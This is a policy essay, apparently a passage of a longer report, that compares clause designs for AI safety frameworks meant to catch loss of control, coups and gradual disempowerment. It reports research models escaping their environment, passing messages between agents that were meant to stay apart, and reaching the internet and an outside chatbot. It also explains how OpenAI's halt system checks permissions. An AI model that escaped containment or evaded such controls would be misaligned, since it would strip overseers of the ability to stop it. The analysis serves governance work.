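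OpenAI already measures part of this. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that stops the output of a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software that runs the model checks a job's permission each time the job requests more output, and rejects the request if someone has marked the job as stopped. The delay can reach 35 seconds because a cache briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate shutdown procedures.

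So a company can quantify control without counting deaths or dollars. But the 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, and much of the delay can come before that. On 20 September, a research model working on a search exercise sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the training network. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before it stopped. The illustrative clause therefore counts time from the first unauthorized action. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies safety engineering methods to a typical coding agent at an AI company, also finds that slow monitoring and intervention can make otherwise sound controls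 ineffective.

A switch of this kind can't reach copies of a model on someone else's servers, because they don't ask OpenAI for permission. That is why the clause also requires the company to account for copies, although it would first have to estimate how many it had missed. Ecologists have the same problem with fish, and solve it by catching them twice:

estimated total = (found in first search × found in second search) / found in both

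Suppose one team finds 40 copies, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100. The teams have found 70 different copies, or 70% of the estimated total, so the company has failed. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every copy is equally easy to find. If some copies are hard for both teams to find, the true share found is lower.

The Hugging Face escape would clearly have triggered the clause. The models passed messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and reached the internet, both through an internal service for storing software packages. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, the day after the service failed.

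The coup would not trigger the clause, because the defence minister can halt his models whenever he likes. The hand-over wouldn't either, unless the drill also required the ministries to keep working while the models were off. The clause would also produce false alarms about models that anyone can download. Nobody can halt or count all the copies of such a model, so even a harmless translation model would trigger it. The company would have to limit the clause to models above some level of capability.

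A common objection to any such number is that people start working to improve the number instead of the thing it measures. A company could hold its drills on easy jobs or define "unauthorized" narrowly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that companies may game thresholds and definitions to reduce their regulatory burden. Casualty thresholds have the same problem. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that a company could argue for a higher death threshold to put its system in a lower risk class.

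Halt time is also a better target than most because, if outsiders choose the job and the moment, the main way to improve the result is to get faster at halting models, which is the clause's purpose. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also finds that ordinary variation in how people work can slowly weaken safeguards, so the drills would have to continue.

Some proposals already go in this direction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends "key control indicators", which set a minimum standard for safeguards, and a commitment to pause if the company can't meet it. In a post on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share, starting with one for how well people can monitor a model. It did not say where that threshold would be or how a developer would pass (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before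 labs build more capable AI*, 2026). In August, members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### Grading what people have lost

A company could instead adapt the stepped scales that governments use for disasters:

For example, a framework could require the company to score each foreseeable outcome from 1 to 3 separately for the people affected, the functions they lose and the time needed to restore those functions. The company would treat an outcome as severe harm if its scores total at least 7 and none of them is 1.

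| Score | People affected | Function lost | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One organisation | A service that is easy to replace | Up to a month |
| 2 | A region or a profession | An essential service, such as paying benefits | Up to five years |
| 3 | A country or more | The ability to change the government or its policies | Longer, or no known way |

The coup scores 9, or 8 if people could remove the new rulers within five years. A month of martial law after an earthquake scores 7, but doesn't count because its time score is 1.

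The hand-over's score rises over time. In the first year it affects the whole country, but officials can easily take the work back, so it scores 5. By the tenth year, say, the benefits office can't work without AI and would need a few years to train new staff. The score is then 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and the clause applies while the country can still recover.

The Hugging Face escape scores only 3. Even an escaped model that nobody could ever bring back under control would score 5 if the worst it did was commit small frauds to pay for its computing.

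This design would also flag some familiar technologies. Electronic payments would score 7 too in a country that had almost given up cash, because everyone would depend on them and bringing cash back might take a few years. People who object that every technology shifts agency have a point here, since cars, electricity and writing all left people dependent on something new.

The drafter could answer by separating dependence from loss of choice. A country without cash can still pass a law to bring it back, so the clause could require a score of 3 for the function lost. That would exclude cashless payments, but it would also exclude the hand-over in its tenth year. The hand-over would qualify only when an elected government could no longer carry out its policies, and by then the clause might be too late to help. A company that wants an earlier warning has to accept some false alarms, such as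 cashless payments.

Another answer is to count only the change that a new model makes. Ziosi and colleagues compare the danger in this to boiling a frog. Suppose no new model may raise the share of public decisions that officials can no longer make unaided by more than three percentage points. If a company releases 12 models and each adds two points, the share rises by 24 points without a breach. The company should therefore compare the share with its level in a fixed year.

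A fixed year does not help with the dozen suppliers in the imaginary country, none of which caused the change alone. For models that exceed a threshold only together, Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how they interact, but warns that the results may not carry over to the real world and that nobody should rely on a simulator alone.

A company can have a duty to help prevent a harm even if it wouldn't be to blame for it. Fishing quotas, for example, limit every boat, although no single boat could empty the sea. Similarly, each AI supplier could be required to report how many public decisions its models make and to include one week a year without AI in its government contracts. But quotas only work because someone counts the total catch, and no AI supplier can see its competitors' contracts. A law would therefore limit the hand-over of public decisions to AI much better than a clause in one company's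 framework.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, much as regulators sort nuclear facilities into categories with their own safeguards. The agencies would set the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. If they used the Hugging Face breach, they would at least have to decide how serious an escape is when nobody gets hurt. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the list does not mention seizures of power or gradual disempowerment.

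### Capping the probability

A cap on probability would resemble the limits in aviation:

A framework could state, for example, that the company will not release a model that raises the probability of a permanent loss of self-government in any country by more than one in 1,000.

In principle, this covers both the coup and the hand-over before either happens. The estimate is the difficult part, and it would have to come mostly from experts.

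Suppose five experts estimate the increase at one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100. The median is one in 10,000, well under the cap, but the average is about one in 450, more than twice the cap. The highest estimate accounts for nine-tenths of that average. The company could therefore release the model if it had agreed to use the median, but not if it had agreed to use the average.

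A safety margin, which the EU's Code of Practice requires, would make the company act at a lower estimate. But no reasonable margin can settle a disagreement in which the highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest. OpenAI is trying to write safety cases for its training runs and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

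A cap for each model also doesn't limit the total risk. If 12 models each added a risk of one in 1,000, and the risks were independent, the combined increase would be about 12 in 1,000. The limit would have to apply to all the models together, which again requires someone to add up their risks.

The Hugging Face escape would count only if the experts took it as evidence that a permanent loss had become more likely. California's reporting rule involves a similar judgement.

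Even so, a company could learn from collecting the estimates. The expert who said one in 100 would have to describe how the loss of control would happen, and the company might be able to prevent it from happening that way. But the estimates are a much weaker basis for an automatic rule.

### Asking an outside panel

The remaining design does not define the harm at all:

> Illustration: The company will consult an independent panel before it sells a model to do the work of soldiers, police officers, judges or election officials, and after any model escapes from its test environment. It will wait up to 60 days for the panel's opinion, publish it, and explain any decision to reject it.

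The clause partly answers the objection that companies should not judge politics, because it applies according to the work the model would do, not on whether the customer's government is legitimate. Soldiers and election officials can refuse to take part in a coup, so replacing them with a model should be reviewed even under a popular government. A panel from outside the company would then consider the harder political questions. It would have to include people from outside the customer's country, because otherwise a defence minister planning a coup could choose its members.

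The clause would bring the coup to the panel if the minister bought the models openly for the army, but not if he misused models the army already had. In the country that handed over its decisions, the panel would hear about the courts but not about the budget or the benefits office.

Extending the clause to all government work would bring in many harmless cases. Suppose a company makes 1,000 sales to governments a year, five of them dangerous, and the trigger flags four of the dangerous sales and a tenth of the harmless ones. The panel would get about 104 cases, 100 of them harmless. Banning every flagged sale would be unreasonable, but reviewing each one for two days would take about 208 working days a year, roughly one full-time job.

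Much depends on who appoints the panel. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits, in which the developer often chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, decided what to examine, and might be able to veto publication. The remedies they list include shared funding, a roster of auditors that a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

OpenAI has an internal version of this procedure. According to 日本時事新聞, the company investigates any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it did harm. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, an internal safety advisory group decides. This trigger doesn't depend on a casualty count, but the people who apply it all work for OpenAI. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has crossed its capability thresholds. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune's *AI safety experts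 say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported that OpenAI might already have crossed one of its own red lines, at which its framework requires it to halt development.

Outside judgement has some support. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the federal government does at large banks and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment and to support independent assessments.

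### The test cases side by side

| Design | Contained escape | Bloodless coup | Gradual hand-over | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt time and copies found | Covered | Missed | Missed, unless services must continue during the drill | Harmless models that anyone can download |
| Stepped scale | Missed | Covered, if the company foresees it | Covered from about the tenth year | Older forms of dependence, such as electronic payments |
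| Probability cap | Probably missed | Covered, if the estimate is high enough | Covered in principle, but the early estimates may be low | Models that one pessimistic expert fears |
| Outside panel | Covered | Covered, if the plotters buy openly | Only where AI does the work of judges | Most of the cases it hears |

A company that wanted to start now could combine the halt time with the panel. Both would have dealt with the Hugging Face breach, and neither requires a measure of freedom or a forecast for the next century. However, the combination would leave most of the hand-over uncovered.

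*Trust but Verify*, the study of California's AI law, warns that rules made too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. This dilemma applies to all four designs. The study proposes that companies disclose evidence and public bodies verify it. Companies could likewise publish their halt times and drill results for a year or two before anyone sets a binding limit. OpenAI has published the 35-second figure, though the figure of two and a half hours is more informative.

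### Attempts to change the lists

Kasirzadeh proposed changes to company frameworks in September 2024. She objected that Anthropic's first policy, which counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model", left out indirect causes, such as AI-generated misinformation that slowly destroys trust in democratic institutions. She suggested that international working groups consider how to include societal disruption in the definition. Anthropic has since replaced its casualty figures with broader wording, but there is no evidence that her criticism was the reason.

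The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Extreme power concentration* that AI could do "enormous and lasting harm" by disempowering most people politically, and that very few people are working to prevent it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have no separate threshold for this danger. Anthropic comes closest, as it recommends that not even a company's chief executive should get significant help from the company's models in causing a catastrophe.

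The longest dispute was over the EU's Code of Practice. The third draft, published in March 2025, required companies to assess the same four risks as the final Code. It put risks to democratic processes, the environment and financial stability on an optional list, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*. The drafters seem to have reasoned that a systemic risk has to arise from the special capabilities of the most advanced models.

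Several groups protested. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this a narrow reading of the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk explicitly includes fundamental rights. The Act's lead negotiators quoted its references to democratic processes in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European Commission's vice-president. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025) added that risks to rights do depend on the model, because they arise partly from how companies train and fine-tune it.

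They got some of what they wanted. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* that the June draft broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes. The final Code lists "risks to society as a whole" as a general type of risk but mentions democratic processes only under harmful manipulation. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) called this a step in the right direction but too abstract to act on, and asked for concrete threats, such as vote suppression, to be named. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights. He also joined other members of the European Parliament in alleging that the Commission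 had allowed last-minute changes that weakened the rules on assessing and reducing risk.

People who want to keep the lists short worry that every addition takes attention away from mass-casualty risks. OpenAI gave a similar reason for setting its bar so high. Human rights campaigners also worry about scarce attention, but they think too much of it goes to speculative risks. In its comments on the Code's first draft, CDT (2024) objected that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to rights for which there was already evidence.

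The lists of covered risks have grown anyway. Bengio and colleagues found that a minority of frameworks cover unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation, and that several developers added manipulation, misalignment or self-copying in 2025. How much a further addition would take away from work on lethal risks depends on its design. A panel on coups would need constitutional lawyers, who would not otherwise be testing models for help with pathogens, but it would still compete for money and executives' time. Drills that measure how quickly a company can halt a model would take little away, because the company needs the same switch to stop a model that is helping someone make a weapon.
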